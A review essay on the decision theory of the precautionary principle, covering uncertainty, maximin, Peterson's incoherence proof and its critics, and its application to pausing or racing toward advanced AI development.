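In *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, Carter and Peterson (2014) ask whether people should need less evidence before taking precautions against worse harms, as Hopster later proposed. If the standard of evidence is the same for every harm, the principle cannot explain why a possible catastrophe deserves special treatment. If the standard depends on how bad the harm is, someone has to judge how bad it is, and people with different interests will disagree. An environmental agency may consider the extinction of an Alaskan salmon species grave, while a construction company may not.

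Carter and Peterson find no satisfactory way to settle such disagreements. Deferring to whoever is most alarmed would set the standard so low that almost anything would meet it. Averaging the two sides' judgments wouldn't work either, because developers have a reason to play down every harm and agencies to exaggerate it, so the average would barely change with the real damage. Their conclusion seems too pessimistic, since officials can look at evidence of the damage instead of polling the interested parties. The problem also matters little for human extinction, which nearly everyone considers terrible. It matters more for deaths from old age, which some people regard as a continuing catastrophe and others as a normal part of life.

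Carter and Peterson's other puzzle is about doubtful estimates. Suppose a study estimates a one-in-a-billion chance that a substance will give someone cancer, but the study has only a 1% chance of being right. Multiplying the two figures gives one in 100 billion. By this method, the substance appears safer the less anyone trusts the study, which is absurd.

The alternative is to set separate limits for the risk and for confidence in the estimate. A regulator might ignore a risk only if it is below one in a million and experts are at least 90% confident of that. The regulator would then ignore a risk just under one in a million if confidence was 91%, but not a risk of one in a trillion if confidence was 89%. Carter and Peterson find this implausible too.

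Hopster defends multiplication, as long as people apply it to the worst outcome they consider realistic. If a climate model predicts a disastrous rise in sea level, people who doubt the model should consider that outcome less likely. This reasoning is right when the doubtful evidence suggests danger. In the cancer example, the evidence suggests safety, so doubting it should make people more worried.

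Ordinary probability theory handles both cases by including what happens if the estimate is wrong. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the study is sound and the risk is one in a billion, and a 10% chance that it is flawed and the risk is one in 10,000. The overall risk is then about one in 100,000, almost all of it from the chance that the study is flawed. Carter and Peterson's multiplication leaves out that chance. The difficulty arises when nobody can say how large the risk would be if the study were flawed.

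### Break-even analysis and its limits

Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, considers what officials can do when they lack such figures. The title refers to the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished measurable risk from uncertainty in 1921. Sunstein calls uncertainty bounded if people know only that a probability lies within some range, such as 10% to 20%, and pure if they cannot give even a range. The difference is one of degree, because a range of 1% to 99% is hardly better than none.

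Break-even analysis can often settle cases of bounded uncertainty. Suppose a cybersecurity rule would cost $100 million and bring between $150 million and $5 billion in benefits, with no way to tell which figure in that range is most likely. The rule is worth adopting because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. For the same reason, banning a new technology would be a mistake if it would cost society $500 million and bring between $600 million and $500 billion in benefits.

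The method also works with ranges of probability. Suppose a technology would bring $900 million in benefits but might cause a disaster costing $90 billion. The expected harm equals the benefit if the chance of disaster is 1%, so officials need to know only whether the chance is above or below 1%.

| Known range for the chance of disaster | Expected harm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.5% | $90 million to $450 million | Allow |
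| 2% to 5% | $1.8 billion to $4.5 billion | Restrict |
| 0.5% to 5% | $450 million to $4.5 billion | No answer |

The method fails when the range includes the break-even point. Sunstein's extreme case is a technology whose costs and benefits could each be anywhere from zero to $900 billion or more, with human extinction among the possible costs.

When probabilities are unknown, some people treat every possibility as equally likely. Sunstein rejects this as arbitrary. The resulting estimate depends on how the possibilities are listed. Listing "disaster" and "no disaster" gives a 50% chance of disaster, but splitting the first into "disaster by accident" and "disaster by misuse" raises it to 67%.

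Another response is to wait until more evidence turns the uncertainty into a measurable risk. US government guidance in force until 2023 suggested that agencies consider deferring a decision when data were lacking, but warned that delay has costs too. An agency could in principle compare the costs and benefits of waiting, but Sunstein observes that it usually cannot, because it lacks the information it would be waiting for.

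Phillips-Robins denies that pure uncertainty is a problem for policymakers. People who say they cannot estimate the chance of a terrorist attack on the New York subway still decide whether to take the train, and their choice shows roughly how likely they think an attack is. Officials must choose too, even if they choose to do nothing. Sunstein replies that his two Labrador retrievers also make choices about cars and mysterious noises that imply probabilities, but this does not mean they know the odds. A choice can reveal what someone believes without showing that the belief rests on evidence. Sunstein concedes, however, that pure uncertainty is rare in regulation.

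### Three objections to eliminating the worst case

Maximin is appealing under pure uncertainty because it requires no probabilities. Sunstein sees serious problems with using it if eliminating the worst case would impose high risks and costs, remove large benefits or possible "miracles", or create new risks whose probabilities are also unknown.

Sunstein illustrates the problem of cost with a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability and just as many lesser disasters with known probabilities, ranging from 1% to 90%. Under maximin, it must spend heavily to eliminate the catastrophes. It might spend all its money on the first and have none left to prevent an extremely bad event with a 90% chance of occurring.

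Following maximin can mean losing miracles, because it compares options only by their worst outcomes. Suppose that, compared with a ban, allowing a technology could bring a net gain of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million. Under maximin, officials should ban it. Most people would risk that loss for a possible gain 200 times as large, even without knowing the odds. Sunstein writes that eliminating the worst risks of AI would likewise mean losing extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth.

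Manson's argument applies again, in a more realistic form, to new risks of unknown probability. If a precaution could plausibly lead to a catastrophe of its own, taking it eliminates one worst case but leaves or creates another.

Sunstein therefore recommends asking how much worse one option's worst outcome is than the other's, and what people would lose by choosing the safer option. Officials can often answer both questions without knowing any probabilities. Maximin makes most sense when one option's worst outcome is far worse and avoiding it doesn't require a very large sacrifice. Sunstein thinks that no simple rule works in the hardest cases and that people must use their judgment.

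Even so, the essay ends by supporting strong protective measures against catastrophes of unknown probability when it would be unwise to wait and learn: "And if we end up taking too many precautions, well, so be it." That is reasonable if unnecessary precautions would only make people somewhat poorer. But the essay gives too little attention to the objections about miracles and new risks, since in those cases excessive precaution could lead to a great many deaths.

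### Regulating or halting AI development

The dispute over how fast companies should develop AI tests these ideas, because both sides predict mass deaths if the other gets its way.

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, law professor Tokson (2024) uses maximin to argue for regulation. He was replying to the computer scientists behind the newsletter *AI Snake Oil*, who held that governments should not act on extinction risks that nobody can quantify. Tokson cites a survey in which most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equally bad at 10% or more. These are only best guesses, but Tokson argues that they have some basis. An expert can estimate and multiply the chances that researchers will build an AI more capable than people, that its goals will conflict with human interests, and that it will then destroy humanity. Each has partial precedents. For instance,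 other species have been dying out at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate since humans came to dominate the planet.

Tokson's argument succeeds against the demand for exact figures, which even the weak version of the precautionary principle rules out. It is less secure as an argument from maximin, because Tokson accepts that regulation could be unjustified if the benefits it prevented were probably greater than the harms, and someone applying maximin would ignore those benefits. Tokson's example is a proposed California law setting basic safety requirements for developers of the most advanced models. People might lose little under such a law, so it comes close to meeting Gardiner's condition that they care little about what they lose.

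A halt would give up much more. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for an international ban on developing advanced AI, on the computing facilities it needs and on research into better algorithms. They want to prevent superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and regard human extinction as almost certain if anyone builds it soon. Someone who shares that belief doesn't need a precautionary principle to support a ban, because weighing the expected harms and benefits would usually favor one too. The principle matters more to people who would halt development over a 10% chance of extinction.

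### Lives lost while waiting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a halt is not a safe option, since about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares building it to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

The simplest version of the argument assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence succeeded, everyone would face the yearly risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which implies an average of about 1,400 more years. If it failed, everyone would die at once. Let *x* be the chance of failure. Building superintelligence now, as opposed to never, raises life expectancy if:

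(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever *x* is below about 97%. That limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If success gave people only 60 years instead of 40, the limit would be 33%. If success had a one in ten chance of giving people 1,400 years and otherwise left them with 40, it would be worth 176 years on average and the limit would be 77%.

Few people want to choose between now and never, so Bostrom also calculates how long to wait if safety research reduces the danger by a fixed percentage each year. The table shows the waiting times his formula gives for several starting points when every year of life counts equally.

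| Chance of extinction if launched now | Danger falls 1% a year | Danger falls 10% a year | Danger falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 7 months |
| 20% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 3.9 years |

Waiting is worthwhile only while it saves more lives than are lost during the delay. About one person in 40 dies during each year of delay. If the chance of extinction falls by a tenth each year, waiting another year stops being worthwhile once that chance falls to about 19%, because the year would then reduce it by only about two percentage points. If research makes hardly any progress, there is little reason to wait unless the initial chance of extinction is extremely high.

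In Bostrom's refined versions of the model, giving less weight to distant years lengthens the recommended wait, as does assuming that people value an extra decade less when they already expect to live for centuries. Giving priority to the worst off usually shortens the wait, because the old and the sick have the least time left. Bostrom also expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study the finished system. In many versions of the model, the best policy is therefore to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely.

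All these results count only the interests of people already alive. On this measure, a technology that killed 97% of people and let the other 3% live 1,400 years would be an improvement, because the average would be 42 years. Including future generations changes the conclusion drastically. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could then be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of AI against other threats to civilisation. It found that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity as a whole, and that selfish people who want to survive should accept more.

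In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom also leaves out what living people want. Most people, he suspects, would not accept even a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in exchange for a thousand years of life, and many care about what happens to humanity after they die. Häggström thinks developers should first obtain the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, which Bostrom does not mention. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that the paper examines one moral view among several, and not the one he would endorse overall.

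The paper therefore does not establish that anyone should accept a 97% risk, or even a 19% one, but it does show that waiting could realistically lead to deaths. Disease and ageing already kill vast numbers of people, although nobody knows how many of those deaths superintelligence would prevent. Gardiner's principle doesn't apply to a long halt for anyone who cares a great deal about preventing those deaths.

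Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. Development might move to less scrupulous countries or into secret military programmes. Computing power could accumulate during the pause, making later progress sudden and harder to control. The organisation that enforced a worldwide ban might become tyrannical, or a temporary ban might become permanent. Several of these outcomes have obvious mechanisms, unlike the nuclear winter in Manson's argument. Bostrom calls them plausible but assigns them no probabilities, so break-even analysis cannot show whether they outweigh the danger a pause would reduce.

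### Racing towards a shared catastrophe

Developers may go ahead even if they agree that waiting would be better for everyone. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) models two rivals racing to deploy an AI that can do all the intellectual work people can. Tan assumes that the winner takes everything and that a catastrophe would harm both equally, whoever caused it.

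In a simplified example, two developers are competing to deploy a system first. Success is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser, but there is a 30% chance that the first system deployed causes a catastrophe, with a loss of 500 for each developer. A developer that deploys first can expect 70 from success and −150 from the possible catastrophe, or −80 in total. If it waits and the other deploys, it can expect −150. A developer that expects its rival to deploy will therefore deploy first, although both would be better off if neither did.

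Making the catastrophe ten times worse changes the totals to −1,430 and −1,500, but deploying first is still better by 70. The catastrophe counts equally against both choices, so its size does not affect the decision. Tan calls the conditions in which rivals deploy despite expecting to lose by it a "suicide region". The region grows as the possible catastrophe gets worse, because the risk then outweighs even larger prizes.

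The result depends on assuming that the other side will deploy anyway. Tan describes a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which two rivals can decide whether to race at all. If the expected loss from catastrophe is greater than the advantage of being first, mutual restraint can be stable. In the example too, if each rival is confident that the other will hold back, waiting is worth 0, which is better than −80. Tan replies that the earlier model applies before a race begins, whereas developers are already racing. That claim cannot be proved from either model, and it matters because a credible agreement could restore the conditions for restraint.

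Tan also proposes that governments make developers liable for enough of the damage to outweigh the prize, or require the winner to share its gains. In the example, an equal split would remove any advantage from being first. Nobody could collect damages after human extinction, but Tan argues that liability could still deter developers because they cannot tell beforehand whether an unsafe system would cause a limited disaster or a total one.

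Maximin gives a single developer in the race little guidance. If its rival will deploy regardless, the worst outcome is the same whether or not the developer waits. Maximin supports a delay only if the delay would remove the worst case, which probably requires the main developers to slow down together.

### Slowing a technology and slowing an instruction

These arguments are about when a technology should exist, and most of them don't apply to how fast an existing AI carries out an order. If superintelligence came a year later, everyone would wait a year longer for any cures it might bring, which is why delay is so harmful in Bostrom's model. If an AI waits a day before carrying out a hospital's order to delete files, only the deletion is delayed. The hospital also doesn't need an agreement with its rivals, because its own delay can protect its files whatever other hospitals do.

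Pausing AI development also differs from delaying a single instruction in what people learn by waiting. A pause helps only if researchers make AI safer in the meantime, and they may not know for years whether they have. To check a single instruction, one person who knows the rules may only need to read it. Someone can therefore support rapid AI development and still want an AI to wait before wiping a database. Someone who opposes development can also want an existing AI to issue a drug recall immediately.

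It is also much rarer for an instruction to risk catastrophe whether it is carried out or delayed, but it is possible. An order to shut down a region's electricity grid might be a disastrous mistake, or it might be the only way to stop a cyberattack from destroying the generators. A general rule in favour of waiting would be as unhelpful there as it is for AI development.

The distinction no longer holds if a delay applies to every step an AI takes. Suppose an AI's search for a new medicine takes 1,000 steps, each depending on the one before. Holding each step for an hour would add almost six weeks, so a rule meant to catch mistaken orders would also postpone the medicine.

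## Whether precaution can be a consistent rule of choice

Sunstein and Manson argued that a strong precautionary principle contradicts itself, because it can forbid both acting and waiting. The philosopher Martin Peterson defended the principle in 2002 as a co-author of the reply to five charges, but in 2006 he proved mathematically that even a modest precautionary rule conflicts with other rules that most people would want a sensible decision-maker to follow. If his argument succeeds, limiting the principle to realistic catastrophes does not save it as a way of choosing between options, though the principle might still guide people's beliefs or the procedure for reaching a decision.

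### Peterson's proof

Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, explains the proof before criticising it. A decision-maker has several options, and the outcome of each depends on facts that nobody yet knows. The decision-maker can rank the outcomes from best to worst and judge which are more likely, without putting numbers on either. Outcomes below some line in the ranking count as "fatal", and the line may be blurred. Peterson considers four conditions:

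- Precautionary rule: if one option is more likely than another to lead to a fatal outcome, prefer the other. This applies only if the two fatal outcomes are equally bad, neither is negligibly unlikely, and the difference in likelihood is large enough to matter.
- Dominance: if one option does at least as well as another whatever the unknown facts turn out to be, do not prefer the other.
- Complete ordering: the decision-maker can compare any two options, and the comparisons fit together. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C, a property called transitivity.
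- Tradeoff condition: if a good outcome becomes more likely and a merely acceptable one less likely, some non-negligible increase in the chance of a fatal outcome would exactly cancel the improvement. Peterson calls this the Archimedean condition.

He proved that nobody can satisfy all four. Since he found the last three reasonable, he rejected the precautionary rule.

Suppose officials are choosing a pesticide for a farming region. Each pesticide might produce a good or poor harvest, and each carries a small chance of a mass poisoning, the only fatal outcome. The table uses exact probabilities for clarity, but the proof does not depend on them.

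| Pesticide | Chance of good harvest | Chance of poor harvest | Chance of mass poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.50 | 0.4990 | 0.0010 |
| Medium | 0.65 | 0.3489 | 0.0011 |
| Strong | 0.80 | 0.1988 | 0.0012 |

If a difference of 0.0002 in the chance of poisoning is large enough to matter, officials who follow the precautionary rule must prefer the mild pesticide to the strong one. But the tradeoff condition requires that better harvests be worth some extra risk of poisoning. Suppose the officials judge that raising the chance of a good harvest from 0.50 to 0.80 exactly makes up for the extra 0.0002. The two pesticides are then equally good, so the officials cannot consistently prefer the mild one, as the precautionary rule requires.

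Officials could follow the precautionary rule consistently by always choosing the mild pesticide in such cases, but they would have to give up the tradeoff condition. Boyer-Kassem therefore thinks it would be more accurate to call the rule inconsistent with other conditions than incoherent.

### Boyer-Kassem's objections

Boyer-Kassem accepts the logic of the proof but raises three objections to its assumptions. One is that the proof leaves out the most important cases, because it compares options by their possible outcomes, and under ignorance nobody can list them all, as happened with the early refrigerants. Peterson (2017), in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, defends the proof against all three objections. He replies to this one that the proof assumes nothing about what the decision-maker knows and requires only that someone with more information could rank the outcomes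 and their likelihoods. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, largely accepts this reply but adds that some outcomes may be impossible to compare however much people learn.

Boyer-Kassem also objects that Peterson's rule is based only on the most likely fatal outcome of each option. Officials might have two ways to repair a leaking nuclear plant. The first kills the repair team if a certain valve fails, which has a 10% chance. The second kills the team if any of five devices explodes. Each device has a 4% chance of exploding and at most one can explode, so the total chance is 20%. Officials who follow Peterson's rule would compare 10% with 4% and choose the second method, although it is twice as likely to kill the team. If they treated the five explosions as a single event, they would choose the first.

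Peterson replied that it is better to describe the explosions as one event. Boyer-Kassem answered that Peterson gave no reason for this, and that the same problem arises when the explosions would do different amounts of harm, which makes grouping them less natural. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, offers a better reply by applying the rule only where each option has a single fatal outcome. A general precautionary principle should at least work in those simple cases, so a conflict there is enough to count against it.

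The remaining objection, to the tradeoff condition, is the most important. Some outcomes are called fatal because ordinary benefits cannot make up for them, so anyone who accepts the precautionary principle in this sense has already rejected the tradeoff condition. Boyer-Kassem adds that it may be unfair to balance an economic gain in one place against deaths in another. Peterson conceded that the intuition behind the condition is "at odds with the precautionary principle." Boyer-Kassem concludes that the proof merely identifies where precaution departs from cost-benefit analysis, and that the choice between them depends on how people value different outcomes.

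This is a good answer to the charge of irrationality, but few defenders of precaution want to reject every tradeoff. Officials who did so would have to choose the mild pesticide even if the strong one would make the whole region prosperous. Steel observes that defenders often dismiss such absolutist readings as unfair distortions. Stefánsson's example of a tradeoff that most people already accept is AI research, which plausibly increases the chance of a catastrophe but may also make roads safer and medical diagnoses more accurate.

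### Allowing some tradeoffs

Steel objected to the tradeoff condition for a different reason. Suppose officials can sort outcomes only into "excellent", "good", "poor" and "catastrophic", and evidence only into rough grades such as "strong" and "minimal". They cannot say how much extra evidence of catastrophe would exactly offset a better chance of an excellent outcome.

Stefánsson avoids this complaint by weakening the condition. His version requires that better prospects at least make up for some increase in the chance of catastrophe, but not that they balance it exactly. People can often make such judgments about goods that have no common measure. Someone may be unable to say how much pleasure a given amount of freedom is worth, but still be sure that a delightful life with little freedom is at least as good as a joyless life with slightly more.

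Officials who accept this weaker condition but still want a precautionary rule have to decide which risks are too small to count. One approach is to ignore small differences in risk between options. Suppose the officials ignore a difference of 0.0001 in the chance of poisoning but act on a difference of 0.0002. They prefer the medium pesticide to the mild one because it gives better harvests and the added risk is too small to count. They prefer the strong pesticide to the medium one for the same reason. But they prefer the mild pesticide to the strong one because the difference in risk between those two is large enough to count.

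Their preferences therefore form a cycle, which violates transitivity. A common argument against such preferences is that a trader could exploit them. The officials would pay a small fee to exchange mild for medium, another to exchange medium for strong, and a third to exchange strong for mild, leaving them with their original pesticide and less money. Stefánsson proves that any rule of this kind conflicts with transitivity if it also allows the weaker tradeoffs. The proof does not use dominance, so it needs fewer assumptions than Peterson's.

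### Judging risks singly or together

Officials can avoid the circle by setting a limit on risk and ignoring any risk below it. Suppose the limit is a 0.0015 chance of a mass poisoning. Officials who review products separately would approve a pesticide with a 0.0010 chance of causing one, and a weedkiller with the same risk. But the chance that at least one of the two causes a mass poisoning is about 0.0020, so under the same rule the officials should reject the pair.

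This violates a principle that Stefánsson calls sub-alternative dominance. If one option is at least as good as another in every part, it should be at least as good overall. Someone who would rather live in Boston than Miami in each season should prefer Boston for the whole year. The principle has exceptions when the parts affect one another. For example, it may be a good idea to have a few drinks on any one evening but a bad idea to have them every evening. Stefánsson excludes such cases, and the conflict remains even if the chemicals do not interact.

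In practice, officials cannot safely judge chemicals one at a time, as makers apply. They would have to consider together every chemical that anyone will ever want to sell, which is impossible. They could instead keep a running total and stop approving chemicals when it reached the limit. But then a weedkiller's approval could depend on whether its maker applied before a competitor, even if both products were equally safe.

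Stefánsson later noted that many rules of choice, not only precautionary ones, give conflicting advice when individually trivial harms add up to a serious one. In *Comment*, Boyer-Kassem draws on the study of how groups can combine their members' opinions on related questions to dispute how widely Stefánsson's results apply.

The inconsistency also seems less troubling than circular preferences, because it reflects the fact that several acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one. An AI that checks orders one at a time can miss this. If it holds only orders with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying data, it won't hold any of 10,000 orders a year that each carry a 1 in 10,000 chance, even though together they make a loss more likely than not.

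### Putting catastrophe first

Paul Bartha, Tyler DesRoches and Daniel Steel instead openly abandon the tradeoff condition. They give avoiding catastrophe lexical priority, which means that no amount of ordinary benefit can outweigh any increase in the probability of catastrophe. The term comes from dictionaries, which order words by their second letter only when the first letters match.

Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, sets out their model. It gives every outcome two scores. The score *u*<sub>1</sub> is −1 if the outcome is catastrophic and 0 if it is not, and *u*<sub>2</sub> measures ordinary costs and benefits. For an option *A*, each score is averaged over the possible states of the world, *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>*n*</sub>, according to their probabilities:

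EU<sub>1</sub>(*A*) = sum over all states *s*<sub>*i*</sub> of *p*(*s*<sub>*i*</sub> given *A*) × *u*<sub>1</sub>(*A* in *s*<sub>*i*</sub>)

EU<sub>2</sub>(*A*) = sum over all states *s*<sub>*i*</sub> of *p*(*s*<sub>*i*</sub> given *A*) × *u*<sub>2</sub>(*A* in *s*<sub>*i*</sub>)

Since *u*<sub>1</sub> is always −1 or 0, EU<sub>1</sub> is simply the probability of catastrophe with a minus sign. The decision-maker should choose *B* over *A* in either of two cases:

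- EU<sub>1</sub>(*B*) is greater than EU<sub>1</sub>(*A*), so *B* is less likely to cause a catastrophe.
- EU<sub>1</sub> is the same for both, and EU<sub>2</sub>(*B*) is greater than EU<sub>2</sub>(*A*).

Suppose a good harvest is worth $1 billion more than a poor one. The mild and medium pesticides then compare as follows.

| Pesticide | Chance of mass poisoning | EU<sub>1</sub> | EU<sub>2</sub> |
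|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.0010 | −0.0010 | $500 million |
| Medium | 0.0011 | −0.0011 | $650 million |

Under the lexical model, officials should choose the mild pesticide because −0.0010 is greater than −0.0011. The extra $150 million from the medium pesticide makes no difference, and neither would an extra $150 trillion. The harvests would matter only if the two chances of poisoning were exactly equal. In an ordinary expected-value calculation, the medium pesticide is better unless a mass poisoning is at least as bad as losing $1.5 trillion, which is $150 million divided by the 0.0001 difference in risk.

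With precise probabilities and a precise definition of catastrophe, the lexical model ranks any set of options without cycles. It also avoids Sunstein's objection that strong precaution forbids everything, because officials choose the option with the lowest total probability of catastrophe, including any catastrophe the precaution itself might cause. When the catastrophe is human extinction, the model leads to the same choices as a rule Bostrom proposed in 2013, long before he calculated how long to delay superintelligence. *Reasonable Precaution or Unjust Discrimination?* (Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne, 2025) applies the model to moral choices that companies and public bodies face, and shows that ordinary expected utility is a special case of its version.

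### The lockdown trilemma

Stefánsson (2024) argues that the lexical model leads to one of three bad results. Suppose that, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, a government defines a catastrophe as 10,000 patients needing intensive care. Its health experts agree that without a lockdown there would be at most 9,999. The economic benefit of avoiding a lockdown is large, so the government plans to keep the country open. Then another expert, whom everyone considers the least reliable, predicts 10,000. There is some chance that this prediction is right. If a lockdown would remove that chance, then under the lexical model no economic benefit, however large, can now justify staying open.

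It is hard to believe that one more patient could matter so much. The government might reply that hospitals can treat only 9,999 patients, so the 10,000th would go without care. That would be tragic, but only one patient would go untreated, and each patient's chance of being that person would be 1 in 10,000.

The government could instead treat the boundary of catastrophe as vague, so that one extra patient never turns an acceptable outcome into a catastrophic one. Suppose each policy in a series leads to one more patient than the last, but also to an economic gain large enough to make up for it. Each policy is then better than the one before. But after enough steps the number of patients is clearly catastrophic, so the first policy is better than the last, and the rankings form a cycle.

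The government might then say that, near the boundary, it is unclear which of two neighbouring policies is right. If it may choose either, its choices can still form a cycle. If it may choose neither, it has no permissible option even though it must adopt one of them. So either tiny differences have extreme effects, choices form a cycle, or no choice is permissible.

Stefánsson argues that the problem applies even to human extinction, because although humanity either survives or does not, the probability of extinction is a matter of degree. In 2008 a few critics, including the biochemist Otto Rössler, warned that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that would destroy humanity. Physicists had excellent reasons to reject the warning, but they could hardly be 100% certain. If running the machine made extinction even slightly more likely than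 leaving it off, under the lexical model they had to abandon it, whatever the benefits.

A plausibility threshold would exclude such a remote danger, but the same difficulty would arise at the threshold. If one more dissenting professor raised the estimated probability from just below it to just above it, the physicists would have to abandon the experiment. A vague threshold would again lead to circular choices or paralysis.

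Stefánsson finds it very hard to believe that the true ranking of outcomes has this structure, but grants that using the model could still produce better decisions in practice. Bartha and DesRoches argue that officials often face urgent, high-stakes decisions without the figures needed for an ordinary calculation. In those cases, a simple rule that puts avoiding catastrophe first may work better than trying to be precise. Stefánsson also acknowledges that the objections rely on unrealistic assumptions, such as forecasts accurate to a single patient.

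The practical defence is strong when one option is clearly more dangerous than another, but weak when the chances of disaster are 0.0010 and 0.0011, because scientists can seldom estimate such rare risks that precisely. Sensible officials would treat the two figures as equal and choose the pesticide with the better harvests. But if they ignore small differences in risk, adding the strong pesticide to the list would make their choices circular again.

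### Weighing first and caution second

*Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2024) extends Peterson's theorem to outcomes that people cannot compare, which Boyer-Kassem doubted anyone could do. Deep uncertainty means that people cannot settle on a single set of probabilities. Two outcomes have incommensurable values when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. For example, people may be unable to say exactly how saving an 80-year-old compares with saving a 10-year-old.

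Stewart drops dominance and the complete ordering, and assumes only that a decision-maker finds at least one option acceptable in any set. The tradeoff condition now requires only that, in at least one case, a decision-maker may accept an option that is sufficiently more likely to lead to catastrophe than the alternative. Peterson's precautionary rule never allows this, so it conflicts with even this weaker condition. Stewart likewise allows some likelihoods to be impossible to compare.

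This result is more general than Peterson's, but it makes the conflict less surprising, because the rule forbids accepting the more dangerous option in any case it covers, while the condition allows it in one such case. Stewart therefore shows that deep uncertainty and incommensurable values do not remove the conflict. But the result also supports Boyer-Kassem's view that the dispute is about whether to accept any tradeoffs.

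Stewart also generalises Peterson's theorem about a stricter rule, under which two options are both acceptable if they have the same total chance of a fatal outcome. Suppose two power plants each have a 3% chance of a deadly accident. The first has a 2% chance of an accident that kills 100 people and a 1% chance of one that kills 1,000. At the second, these chances are reversed. Under the rule, officials may choose either plant, even though the first is obviously better because the larger accident is less likely there.

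Stewart suggests applying the two kinds of reasoning in turn. Officials first keep only the options that have the highest expected value under at least one reasonable estimate of the probabilities. From these, they choose the option whose lowest expected value across those estimates is highest. Suppose scientists estimate a 1% to 10% chance that a new technology is dangerous. The figures in the table are in millions of dollars.

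| Policy | Value if safe | Value if dangerous | Expected value at 1% | Expected value at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 100 | −1,000 | 89 | −10 |
| Limit | 60 | −100 | 58.4 | 44 |
| Ban | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Officials eliminate the ban because it is never the best option in this range. Allowing the technology is best at 1%, and limiting it is best at 10%. Limiting it has the higher minimum, 44 compared with −10, so officials choose limits. Under maximin they would have chosen the ban. If scientists agreed on one probability, Stewart's procedure would be the same as maximising expected value. If scientists could not rule out any probability, officials would not eliminate the ban, because it is best when danger is certain, and they would choose it, as under maximin.

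This order reverses that of the lexical model, which puts avoiding catastrophe first. Stewart expects strong supporters of precaution to prefer the lexical model. Others may dislike both models, because a vast gain in either safety or ordinary benefits seems worth some sacrifice of the other.

Stewart's procedure can also change which option is chosen when a different, unchosen option is removed. Suppose a farmer thinks the chance of a wet year is between 20% and 80%. One crop earns 10 in a dry year and nothing in a wet one. Another earns 11 in a wet year and nothing in a dry one. A mixture earns 4 either way. The mixture doesn't have the highest expected value at any probability in that range, so the farmer eliminates it. The farmer then chooses the wet-weather crop, whose lowest expected value is 2.2, over the dry-weather crop, whose lowest is 2. If the dry-weather crop becomes unavailable,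 the mixture has the highest expected value at some probabilities in the range, so it is no longer eliminated. Its guaranteed 4 exceeds the wet-weather crop's lowest expected value, and the farmer switches to the mixture.

### Caution without a cut-off

Buchak's method of giving extra weight to worse outcomes needs neither a strict order of priorities nor a line between catastrophes and other harms. If officials use the cautious version described earlier, in which they square the chance of doing at least as well as each outcome, they prefer the mild pesticide to the medium one if a mass poisoning is worse than losing about $860 billion, compared with $1.5 trillion in the ordinary calculation. One more patient or a slightly higher probability never makes every benefit irrelevant.

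Because it allows tradeoffs, the method also satisfies the conditions that Peterson used against the precautionary rule. Buchak notes that satisfying them requires only the very weak assumption that shifting probability from a worse outcome to a better one always makes an option more attractive.

This kind of caution applies even when the probabilities are known. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* calls it risk-avoidance and argues that it is a better foundation for the precautionary principle than ambiguity-aversion, or pessimism about unknown odds, because risk-avoidance picks out the right ethical facts. The pesticide case supports this. If scientists established that the chances of poisoning were exactly 0.0010 and 0.0011, ambiguity-aversion would no longer give the officials any reason for special caution, even though the people who might be poisoned would have just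 as much to lose.

Someone still has to decide how much extra weight is reasonable. Buchak tentatively puts the limit near five times as much weight on the worse half of the possible outcomes as on the better half. Maximin exceeds that limit because it gives the better outcomes no weight. The method needs at least rough probabilities, but scientific models need not agree on a single figure. If most of them put the chance of disaster above some small level, they may all support the same precaution.

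### Which versions survive

Peterson's theorem does not apply to the weak version of the precautionary principle, because ruling out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay does not rank options. Versions that do rank options can also avoid the theorem's conclusion, but each has a drawback.

| Version | Price |
|---|---|
| Ignore small differences in the chance of catastrophe | Preferences can run in a circle |
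| Ignore chances of catastrophe below a limit | Officials may approve several things separately that they should reject together |
| Put avoiding catastrophe first (the lexical model) | A tiny difference in risk can outweigh any benefit |
| Weigh expected values first, then apply caution (Stewart) | The choice can depend on an option that nobody would take |
| Give worse outcomes more weight (Buchak) | No harm has absolute priority, and officials need at least rough probabilities |

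The concession Buchak's approach requires seems easiest to accept when rough probabilities are available, since most defenders of precaution already allow some tradeoffs. The lexical model is a reasonable shortcut when one option is clearly more likely to cause a catastrophe and avoiding it requires little sacrifice.

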